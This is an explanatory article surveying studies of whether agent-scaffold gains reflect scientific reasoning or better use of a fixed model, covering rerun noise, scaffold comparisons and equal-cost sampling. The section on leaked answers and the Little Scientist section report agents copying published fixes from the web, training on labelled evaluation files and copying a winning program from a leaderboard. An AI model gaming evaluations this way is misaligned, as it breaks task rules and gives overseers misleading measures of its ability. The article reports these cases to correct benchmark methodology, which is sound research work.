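# Are gains from agent scaffolding evidence of general scientific reasoning, or of better use of a fixed base model?

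## What a scaffold adds to a model, and what the two explanations predict

An AI agent is a language model that runs inside software, called a scaffold, which gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. Researchers use such agents to analyse data, plan chemical syntheses and operate laboratory instruments. Developers can rewrite the scaffold without changing the model, and this often raises the agent's score on a test. People disagree about what such a gain shows. It may be evidence that the agent reasons as a scientist does, by forming, testing and revising hypotheses in fields that are new to it. It may also mean only that the same model had more tries, more information or a better filter on its answers. The difference matters for predicting how the agent will do on a new problem, because a gain that came from a filter will disappear on problems where nobody can build one.

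The base model is the trained language model. Its weights, the numbers it uses to compute the next piece of text, are set in training and do not change during a comparison of scaffolds. The scaffold is the software around the model: prompts, tool connections, memory, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the rules for stopping. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a simulated instrument. Gains are usually measured against the bare model, which is the same base model working on the task with as little scaffold as possible.

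Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that carries out the run. In practice, that program keeps reassembling the prompt and the tool list as it runs, so the distinction isn't very useful, and "scaffold" can cover both.

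### One loop, step by step

Suppose an agent has to identify the metal ion in a colourless solution, which could be silver, lead or barium. It has a small volume of sample and a tool that mixes two solutions and reports any colour or solid that appears. The task is modelled on a simulated laboratory that Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues built for the experiments in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026).

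1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task, the list of candidates, a description of each tool and the required format for an answer. It sends this text to the base model.
2. The base model writes a continuation. It notes that silver chloride and lead chloride are white solids while barium chloride dissolves, and it requests the mixing tool with the sample and hydrochloric acid.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the model's text, runs the tool and receives one line back: a white solid formed.
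4. The scaffold adds that line to the history and calls the model again with the whole history. The model keeps nothing from its earlier call, so it has the acid result only because the scaffold put it back in front of it.
5. The model drops barium. It asks to mix a fresh portion of the sample with potassium chromate, since silver chromate is brick red and lead chromate is yellow. The solid is yellow.
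6. The model answers "lead". The scaffold recognises a final answer and stops, as it would also have done at a limit on the number of steps.

The record of all this, with the written reasoning, the tool calls and the observations in order, is the trace.

In this run, the model supplied the chemistry and chose the tests. The tool supplied two facts about the sample that the model could not have found by reasoning alone, and the scaffold carried the history from one call to the next. Another scaffold might run the loop five times and report the most common answer, or add a prompt instruction to rule out two candidates before answering. Either change could raise the score without changing the model's weights.

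### The agent as a policy

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) formally describes loops of this kind as language decision processes. A language decision process is a partially observable Markov decision process (a standard model of step-by-step choice by an agent that sees only part of the world's state) whose actions and observations are in natural language. It consists of an alphabet, sets of states, actions and observations, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent then observes, a reward, and a discount on later rewards. In the ion task, the state is the exact composition of every vessel, an action is a call to the mixing tool, an observation is the reported colour, and the reward is 1 for the right ion. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, or a probability for each possible action, from what the agent has observed.

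Ríos-García and colleagues split that policy into two parts:

$$\pi_{\text{agent}} = f(\pi_{\text{model}},\ \pi_{\text{scaffold}})$$

Each $\pi$ gives probabilities for the next action based on the task prompt and the history so far, not the hidden contents of the vessels. The model part governs the choice of each next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the scaffold part governs prompting strategy, the routing of tool calls, memory and the order of operations. The function $f$ combines the two parts, but its form is unspecified. It may not be a simple sum, which would let an experimenter find the scaffold's contribution by subtracting the bare model's score from the agent's. The same scaffold may help one model and hurt another, which statisticians call an interaction, and only an experiment that varies both parts can detect it.

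Narayanan and colleagues also draw agents as graphs in which some nodes sample from the language model and others run ordinary code. A bare model is a single sampling node. An agent with document retrieval has a search node that feeds a document to the sampling node. Rejection sampling has several sampling nodes that all lead to one piece of code, which keeps the preferred output. ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action, has two sampling nodes in a row. All four can use the same weights, but only ReAct adds a node specifically for reasoning.

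### Whether tools belong to the scaffold

Authors draw the line between scaffold and environment in different places, and the size of a "scaffold effect" depends on where they draw it. Ríos-García and colleagues assign tools to the environment, so every agent in their comparison has the same tools and two scaffolds can differ only in prompting and control. Joshi, Shethia and Lam (2026), in *SHELDON*, also define the tools as part of the problem. Gertler and colleagues count the tool interface as part of the harness, but not what the agent works on, such as the code it is editing. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness most broadly, as all code and configuration other than the model, including the file system and the browser.

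Some invented figures show the consequence. An agent that identifies ions scores 40 percent. Its developers add a tool that looks up the colours of precipitates, which raises the score to 70, and then improve the prompt, which raises it to 75. The scaffold added 35 points if the tool counts as part of it, but only 5 if the tool counts as part of the environment. Two authors could therefore both describe this experiment correctly, one reporting that scaffolds hardly matter and the other that they account for nearly half of the final score.

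The safest convention is to count a function the model can call as a tool, and the connection to it (the description the model reads and the code that passes on its request) as scaffold. Adding a tool is then separate from changing the scaffold, and readers can ask whether the two agents being compared had the same tools. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) further divides the scaffold into general parts, such as a file system and context management, and parts that a developer wrote for one family of tasks. This distinction is useful because a gain from task-specific parts gives much less reason to expect success on other kinds of tasks.

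Memory raises a smaller problem of the same sort. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) classes reasoning and retrieval from memory as internal actions, whereas Narayanan and colleagues count only interactions with the outside world as actions and treat the rest as part of the policy. Two step counts may therefore not be comparable. Gertler and colleagues also point out that developers often do the last rounds of a model's training inside a particular harness, so a "fixed" model may already suit one scaffold better than others.

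### A testable meaning for general scientific reasoning

The psychologists Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, described scientific reasoning as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Klahr, Zimmerman and Matlen, in *Improving Students’ Scientific Thinking*, describe evaluating evidence as the process that links the two. By this definition, an agent that reasons scientifically should form hypotheses, choose tests that tell them apart, and revise its beliefs based on the results.

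Each of these leaves observable signs. A test distinguishes two hypotheses if they give some outcome $o$ different probabilities, that is, if $P(o \mid h_1) \neq P(o \mid h_2)$. The agent doesn't need to calculate with Bayes' rule, but its revisions should agree with the rule at least in direction, moving belief towards the hypothesis that made the observed outcome more probable. Suppose an agent skips the acid, adds potassium chromate, sees a yellow solid and correctly answers "lead". Barium chromate is also yellow, so the result excluded silver but did not distinguish lead from barium. The agent earned full marks partly by luck, and its score is the same as the careful run's.

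Whether a model's scientific reasoning is general has to be tested separately. Klahr and colleagues distinguish domain-specific from domain-general knowledge. Knowing that lead chromate is yellow is specific to chemistry, while choosing a reagent that distinguishes the remaining candidates relies on a strategy that would work equally well for finding a fault in a circuit. They also observe that researchers have to study general skills within a particular domain. A high score in chemistry alone therefore reflects a mix of both kinds of knowledge. To find general scientific reasoning, an experimenter has to test the model in several domains, including unfamiliar ones, and preferably supply the necessary facts so that ignorance of them isn't mistaken for bad reasoning.

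### Four ways to score higher without reasoning better

A gain counts as "better use" of a model if it comes from any of four sources, none of which requires the model to get better at forming, testing or revising hypotheses.

The simplest thing a scaffold adds is more attempts. If one independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A program that picks at random among three ions will pick the right one at least once in 87 percent of batches of five guesses. Extra attempts are easy to overlook when a scaffold spreads them across retries after errors, parallel copies of the model or instructions to keep working.

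Multiple attempts help little unless something selects among them, and selection by a checker is itself a source of gain. The random guesser scores 87 percent if the checker has access to the correct answer, but only one third if the scaffold takes a majority vote instead. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish these two settings and note that voting also requires answers that fall into natural groups, such as the names of ions, which rules out research plans. Checkers range from legitimate ones that will be available in real use, such as a program's own tests, to ones that use the benchmark's answer key.

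The third source is outside information or computation. For example, a table of precipitate colours supplies chemical facts the model lacks, and a code interpreter does arithmetic the model gets wrong.

The last things a scaffold adds are memory and an interface. If the scaffold trims a long history and loses the acid result, the model has to consider barium again. A scaffold that keeps the result will score higher even though the model reasons no better. Rodionov makes the related point that an agent can have information without using it. A controller that applies a rule at the right moment can help even when the agent's instructions already contained the rule. He also warns that better use of information, more reliable control and extra computation can act together, which makes it hard to credit a gain to any one of them.

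### Why the choice is not a clean either/or

Since the weights stay the same, a gain cannot be a new ability that the model has learned. Anything the agent picks up during a run is stored in the history and is lost when the history is deleted. That leaves three possibilities.

The scaffold may reveal reasoning the model already had. Getting a model to show an existing ability is called elicitation. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, writes that published scores "conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do". If a model distinguishes lead from barium as soon as it is prompted to list its candidates, the gain is evidence of reasoning, and the bare model's low score understated its ability.

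The reasoning may instead belong to the combined system of model and scaffold. SHELDON is a clear example, because its scaffold prescribes the two-space search that Klahr and Dunbar described. It keeps separate lists of hypotheses and observations, and the agent marks each pair as support, refutation, neutral or unresolved. It first investigates each hypothesis alone, then runs a further stage to find tests that discriminate among them. A finding that has appeared only once cannot refute a hypothesis. The model carries out each step, but the scaffold ensures that the comparison happens. This is a stronger constraint than advice in a prompt, which, as Gertler and colleagues note, a model can ignore. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the point more generally, locating agency in the coupling of the model with its surroundings. The scaffold's structure may also come from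 another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one without changing its weights, so the weaker model works with structure that the stronger one supplied. This matters a good deal when assessing what the weaker model can do, though it may not matter to someone who just wants a working laboratory assistant.

The remaining possibility is that the scaffold makes better use of the model without improving reasoning anywhere, and a single gain can combine all three. Experimenters try to separate them by changing one thing at a time. In equal-cost sampling, they give the bare model as many independent attempts as the agent's budget allows and keep the one a checker scores highest (best-of-k). In an ablation, they remove one component, such as a tool, and measure what changes. They can also swap the base model, move to unfamiliar problems or read the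 traces. No single method is enough. An agent with a good look-up table will beat repeated sampling, and so will an agent that reasons better, so experimenters have to remove the table to tell the two apart. The predictions below assume a gain larger than the difference between two identical runs.

| Test | The model already had the reasoning | The reasoning belongs to model and scaffold together | Better use, no better reasoning |
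|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost sampling of the bare model | Closes part of the gap at most, if the ability shows in some attempts | Leaves most of the gap | Closes the gap if the gain came from attempts or selection; leaves it if it came from information or memory |
| Removing a tool | Gain survives if the agent can still get evidence | Gain survives, but disappears with the prescribed procedure | Gain disappears with the tool that supplied the information or computation; otherwise it stays |
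| Changing the base model | Large gain only for models that have the ability and do not show it unprompted | Gain for any model able to carry out the separate steps | Gain for most models, varying with their skill with the tools and their success rate per attempt |
| Unfamiliar problems | Gain carries over with the scaffold unchanged | Gain carries over as far as the procedure is free of task-specific content | Gain carries over only where the same kind of checker, information or memory still helps |
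| Content of traces | Discriminating tests and revised beliefs, beyond what the scaffold dictates | The same steps, at the points where the scaffold calls for them | Reasoning like the bare model's, with more tries, more look-ups or fewer lost results |

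## Checking that the gain is larger than rerun noise

An agent's score varies between runs of the same setup, so a reader needs to know how much it varies before asking where a gain came from.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured rerun noise on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which unit tests check an agent's fixes. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two sampling temperatures ten times. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the spread, because rounding and batching on the server still occasionally change a token. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a missing method in the Django web framework, then phrased its next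 sentence differently. In one run it searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Results also vary between reruns outside software repair. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an identical rerun on 15 simulated retail tasks moved a score from 0.733 to 0.867. The same model's scores had spanned a range of 0.2 across four scaffolds. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran every agent configuration five times on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. In 42 percent of configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical spread between runs of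 one pairing was larger than the spread between the six averages, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

### Flip rates, paired intervals and equivalence bounds

The remedy is to run both conditions at least twice on the same tasks and line up the results task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new scaffold solves, $c$ the number that only the old one solves, and $n$ the number of tasks. Then

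$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Suppose the old scaffold solves 50 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 56, gaining 11 tasks ($b = 11$) and losing 5 ($c = 5$). The flip rate is 16 percent, and the difference is 6 points, with a standard error of 4.0 points and a 90 percent interval from −0.5 to 12.5. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 21 percent of the time (McNemar's exact test). When the old scaffold is run again with nothing changed, it solves 52 tasks, gaining 8 and losing 6, for a flip rate of 14 percent. These results therefore don't yet show that the new scaffold is better.

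Pairing reduces the standard error because tasks that both scaffolds solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference between them. Treating 50 and 56 as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 7.0 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-level differences as one way to reduce this variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging over repeated predictions makes even smaller differences detectable.

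A gain that fails this test may still exist. To claim that two scaffolds perform alike, an experimenter must choose the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole 90 percent interval lies within ±5. The example doesn't support that claim, since its interval reaches 12.5. With 1,000 tasks, of which 84 flip one way and 76 the other, the difference is 0.8 points and the interval runs from −1.3 to 2.9, which rules out a difference of more than 3 points either way.

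The flip rate can mislead when reported alone. A task that an agent solves with probability $p$ flips between identical runs with probability $2p(1-p)$. Between two scaffolds that solve it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it flips with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$, which is one half whenever $p_1$ is one half, regardless of $p_2$. A scaffold that raised the success rate on every such task from 50 to 70 percent would therefore flip, on average, as many tasks as a rerun. The gain would show only in the direction of the flips, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel between identical runs but not between these two scaffolds.

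Detecting a small gain takes many runs. If a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, detecting a difference $\delta$ four times in five takes about $2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each agent. At the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36.

### Three production scaffolds on seven models

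Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between reruns. They used the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and does not manage a history that grows too long, while the other two add file and search tools, long system prompts and automatic shortening of the history. Liu and Han ran seven base models in all three scaffolds on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the two hardest bands, which annotators judged to need an hour or more of work. They also ran four of the models on the other 447 usable tasks. They reran every model, five of them in all three scaffolds.

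On the hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and swapping the base model changed 26 percent. Equal flip rates can hide a real difference, so much of the evidence comes from two further checks. Liu and Han compared the sets of files that two attempts at a task ended up editing, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Reruns scored 0.80, scaffold swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. They also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably wins. In 12 cases, two scaffolds had different outcomes on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce.

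No scaffold led across the models. On the hard tasks each had the highest score on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. The larger task set gives tighter estimates (differences in points, first scaffold minus second, with 90 percent intervals):

| Scaffolds compared | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | +2.0 [+0.4, +3.9] | +1.6 [0.0, +3.2] | −1.4 [−3.7, +1.0] | −1.8 [−4.7, +1.1] |
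| Claude Code − OpenCode | +1.8 [+0.2, +3.5] | −0.2 [−1.8, +1.4] | +7.9 [+4.8, +10.9] | +2.9 [−0.3, +6.1] |
| mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode | −0.3 [−1.7, +1.2] | −1.8 [−3.2, −0.4] | +9.2 [+6.1, +12.3] | +4.7 [+1.6, +7.8] |

Eight of the twelve intervals lie within ±5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of prompt and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

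The clearest exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode cuts off any response at 32,000 tokens and does not ask the model to continue. On this task set, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts failed. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, it passed 99 of 146 attempts instead of 86, though the gain falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). If truncation is the cause, the scaffold was discarding unfinished work, and the lost points don't measure how well the model reasons.

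With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with an interval from 7 to 23. It solved 27 of 45 tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This lead deserves less confidence than the deficit, because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small task set, and the same two scaffolds were under 2 points apart on the larger set. Still, which scaffold does better can evidently depend on the model.

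A gap between scaffolds can be statistically significant in one run but not when runs are pooled. On the first pass through the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second pass, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correction for multiple comparisons. Pooled over both passes, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

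Costs differed more than scores, though again only on some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. A light scaffold is not always cheap, either. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest prompt but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps against 104 in Claude Code and each step resends the history.

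The design could also easily have missed a true effect of 2 or 3 points on one model, which is the size of many advertised scaffold gains. With 45 tasks and the usual rate of flips, no difference, however large, has the customary 80 percent chance of being detected, and a 13-point difference is detected about half the time. With the larger set, the detectable difference is about 5 points.

### Unequal connections and leaked answers

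Reruns measure random error, but they don't reveal errors that affect every run in the same way. One source of such errors is the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the scaffold OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 software issues. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write out its fix as a patch, and a wrong line number or missing line break could make the patch unusable. It solved 19.3 percent of the tasks, and 69 percent of its patches could not be applied. With a full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own code extracted the patch, and the score rose to 71.2 percent. Both scores are averages over three runs, so the gain is far larger than noise, but it came mostly from getting the fixes into a form that the tests could score. (Liu and Han quote the two scores as 19.1 and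 73.4 percent.)

With the full adapter, Zheng and colleagues still found larger differences than Liu and Han did. The scores of seven scaffolds, each run three times, spanned 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points with each of the other two models. Liu and Han's near-ties therefore hold for three well-developed products but not for scaffolds in general.

The other cause is leaked answers. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so the accepted fixes are online. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the network for all the results they reported. If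 only one of two scaffolds had offered a web tool, it would have shown a large, repeatable gain from copying.

Even with the network blocked, an agent may still have access to the answer. Zheng and colleagues found that some task environments still held later versions of the code in their Git history, including the reference fix. After they deleted that history, none of eight models scored higher in OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. These were single runs, so the smaller drops, such as 2.0 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, could be noise. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a related problem when they audited the code their agents delivered. In ten of 312 runs, the agent had broken the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores.

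### Smaller paired comparisons

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold. For the same model, scores differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and the intervals for all but the 8-point gap included both positive and negative values. Tokens per solved task differed about fortyfold.

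A small average can hide larger effects that cancel out. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared each vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks, with two runs of each. The vendor's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5, and both intervals included zero. The Opus figure combined a 9.0-point deficit on 61 repository tasks with a 23.7-point lead on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the interval for the contest lead runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points, so the pattern needs a fresh test. The tasks were also unusual because he deliberately included all 24 on which the two vendors' agents disagreed in an earlier screening.

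Equal totals can also hide real or apparent differences between scaffolds. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) describes two scaffolds that solved almost the same number of issues with one model, but each solved dozens that the other missed. Rerunning a single scaffold would produce some of this disagreement. If 13 percent of outcomes flip between runs, two runs of the same setup over 400 issues would disagree on about 52.

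Some scaffold changes produce gains much larger than rerun noise. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a 20,480-token window and compared a scaffold that kept the full conversation with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first scaffold and 72 with the second, and three other models also improved. The gain arose where the history no longer fit in the window, which suggests better use of limited memory.

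### Swapping a scaffold and adding one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han also compared scaffolds on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where no two differed by more than 2 points, and on 150 data-analysis questions, where Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. The scaffold comparison closest to laboratory science is in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which has 16 engineering design tasks in physics. Moving GPT-6.1 Sol from Codex CLI to mini-SWE-agent raised its score on four tasks and lowered it on eleven, but each configuration ran only once per task, so there is no way to tell how much of the change was noise.

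These studies also mostly compare one working scaffold with another. Even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run code, read the error and try again, which a bare model cannot do. Two scaffolds can score about the same while both score far higher than the bare model, so finding no difference between them is not evidence that scaffolding adds little.

Wiedmann and colleagues' science tasks show how different the two comparisons can be. Their agents had access to published specialist models, which they had to find and operate. On RNA structure prediction, the bare model scored 0.000 on a scale up to 1, and the agents averaged 0.628 in the 62 percent of runs they finished. Counting the unfinished runs as zero lowers the agents' average to 0.39. On multiple-choice astronomy questions, the bare model answered 97 percent correctly and the agents only 69 percent, because nearly all of them handed the questions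 to a specialist model weaker than themselves. Both effects are far too large to be rerun noise. However, the RNA gain depended on a specialist model's predictions, and more reruns cannot separate that model's contribution from any reasoning by the agent.

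## Comparing the scaffold with repeated sampling at equal cost

An agent that writes a program, tests it and revises it fifteen times has fifteen chances to produce a good one, and its scaffold keeps the best, while a bare model that answers once has only one chance. Equal-cost sampling lets the bare model make as many attempts as the agent's budget allows and uses the same checker to pick the best. If that attempt scores as high as the agent, extra attempts and selection are enough to explain the gain.

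### What independent attempts can reach

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the word "coverage" for the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{coverage}(k) = \text{mean over tasks of } \left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

Coverage depends on how the success rate varies across tasks, not just on its average. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts and gets five attempts per task. If $p$ is 0.2 on every task, coverage is $1-0.8^5$, or 67 percent. If $p$ is 0.4 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, the average is still 20 percent, but coverage is half of $1-0.6^5$, or 46 percent. An agent that solved 55 percent of the tasks would therefore do worse than repeated sampling if the tasks were equally hard, but better if the model could never solve half of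 them.

Real tasks usually vary widely in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculated that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time, would reach 96 percent coverage in ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Its measured success rates give 61 percent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Repeated sampling can still produce large gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Brown and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent coverage with 250. An experimenter therefore has to run the repeated attempts, since an estimate based on the average success rate could be wrong by tens of percentage points.

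The result also depends on how attempts are divided among tasks. If $p$ is 0.2 for every task and sampling stops at the first success, a limit of five attempts uses only 3.4 per task on average, which leaves a third of the budget for tasks that are still unsolved. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, proved that the best policy built from independent attempts, for a given total, is to make one attempt at each unsolved task in turn and drop tasks once solved. An agent that stops early on easy tasks should therefore be compared with repeated sampling that also stops early.

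### Choosing among attempts without a reliable checker

A scaffold can achieve the coverage score only if it can recognise a right answer among the attempts. If it has no checker and picks one of the five attempts at random, its score falls back to 20 percent.

Most checkers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the scaffold submits a random accepted answer. For a single task, Iyengar derives

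$$P(\text{right answer submitted}) = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^k\right], \qquad a=\tau p, \quad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, five attempts give 54 percent instead of 67. More attempts cannot raise the score above $a/s$, which is 69 percent, because they also produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produce more of these false acceptances on programming tasks. When wrong submissions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. Majority voting also has a limit. In Iyengar's data, it stalled near 43 percent on MATH while coverage reached 98.

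A comparison between an agent and independent attempts is fair only if both have the same checker. *EvoMAS* (2026) compared evolved teams of agents with single software agents that had at least as large a token budget, and used the same language-model judge to choose among the single agents' attempts. For one model, ten independent attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.6 to 37.8 percent, while restarting the agent in a loop left it at 33.6. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the evolved teams kept a lead of 7.7 points at matched budget. Repeated sampling with that judge doesn't explain the lead, though a better judge might have narrowed it.

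"Equal cost" can also mean equal tokens, money, attempts or calls to the checker, and each measure can give a different winner, so any claim of equal cost has to specify the unit. In *AgentGA* (2026), a single agent and an evolving population each had an allowance of 180 attempts, but 14 of the 16 single agents stopped before using 90 percent of it, after a median of 22.5 attempts. The paper therefore describes the comparison as matched in allowance, not in compute.

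### The Little Scientist

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) compares a scaffolded agent with repeated sampling at equal cost on a scientific problem. The scaffold makes the agent follow the scientific method. In each iteration, the base model, GLM-4.7, writes a hypothesis about why a change to its program should improve the score, predicts a range for the new score, writes the code and submits it to an evaluator. In the next iteration, it has to reconcile the prediction with the result. It also keeps a notebook of what seems to cause what. The scaffold requires a written file at each step because, when the model was only told to follow the scientific method, it skipped predictions or wrote hypotheses after the fact. When progress stalls, a second agent works on the problem without the history, using a random idea from another discipline.

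The problem was motif discovery, which means finding the short DNA pattern, or motif, where a given protein binds. The program has to find the motif from a couple of hundred DNA sequences that the protein bound. Each proposed motif is scored by AUROC, the probability that a real binding sequence matches it better than a control sequence does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The agent wrote an algorithm, DALE, that counts short DNA words of six lengths. It takes the most frequent words and the words that occur in many different sequences as starting points, refines each into a pattern, and ranks the patterns. Across 132 proteins, DALE averaged 0.842 and ran 11 times faster than STREME, the default tool in a standard software suite, which averaged 0.803. The agent had received feedback on 15 of those proteins, but DALE's lead is almost the same without them (0.040 instead of 0.039).

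The agent had followed the steps of scientific research and produced a good algorithm, the kind of result people cite as evidence of scientific reasoning. Smith then tested whether following those steps had contributed to the result.

### Ten versions of the loop against one-shot draws

Smith preregistered an experiment that removed parts of the scaffold, and later added several versions through dated amendments. Each of the ten versions had ten runs of up to 15 evaluated iterations, all with the same model, starting program and 15 training proteins. Smith also collected two pools of one-shot draws, in which a fresh agent wrote one program and stopped. The 114 draws from the full scaffold's prompt had a mean of 0.764, and the 88 draws from a plain loop's prompt had a mean of 0.780. By resampling, Smith estimated the expected best of 15 draws at 0.846 for both pools, a figure that a loop that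 learns from its results should beat.

| Version of the loop | Score after 15 iterations | Best score in whole run | Compared with best of 15 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: problem, interface, starting program, last attempt | 0.890 | 0.891 | Above both pools |
| Full scaffold without reconciliation | 0.854 | 0.857 | Above one pool, borderline above the other |
| Plain loop plus record files | 0.850 | 0.854 | Above one pool, level with the other |
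| Full scaffold without causal notebook | 0.849 | 0.861 | Borderline above one pool, level with the other |
| Plain loop, no scientific-method steps | 0.846 | 0.861 | Level with both |
| Full scaffold without predictions | 0.843 | 0.848 | Borderline below one pool, level with the other |
| Full scaffold, feedback reduced to one score | 0.832 | 0.843 | Below both |
| Plain loop, feedback reduced to one score | 0.811 | 0.823 | Below both |
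| Full scaffold with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 | 0.818 | Below both |
| Full scaffold | 0.794 | 0.803 | Below both |

Some runs continued past 15 iterations, so the whole-run scores come from more attempts than the pools had. The fair comparison is between 0.846 and the scores after 15 iterations.

The full scaffold scored lowest and used about 111 million tokens per run, 7 to 8 times the roughly 15 million used by 15 fresh draws. Most of the scaffold's tokens went to rereading its own accumulated files, and only about 2.5 percent went to explicit reasoning. The minimal prompt scored higher than the fresh draws and used fewer tokens, at 6.9 million per run.

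The predictions give a more direct view of the agent's reasoning. In the five versions that asked for them, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61 percent of the time. Most misses were too optimistic, except in the worksheet version, where they split evenly between optimistic and pessimistic. Prediction accuracy did not improve during a run, which suggests that the agent was not revising a working model of the problem. The lowest figure, 32 percent, came from the version without reconciliation, so reconciliation may have helped the agent predict its scores even though it didn't improve them.

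The control was contaminated when two one-shot agents read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of a winning program from the plain loop. Smith deleted all 36 draws from that period before the analysis.

### Held-out data and over-optimised scores

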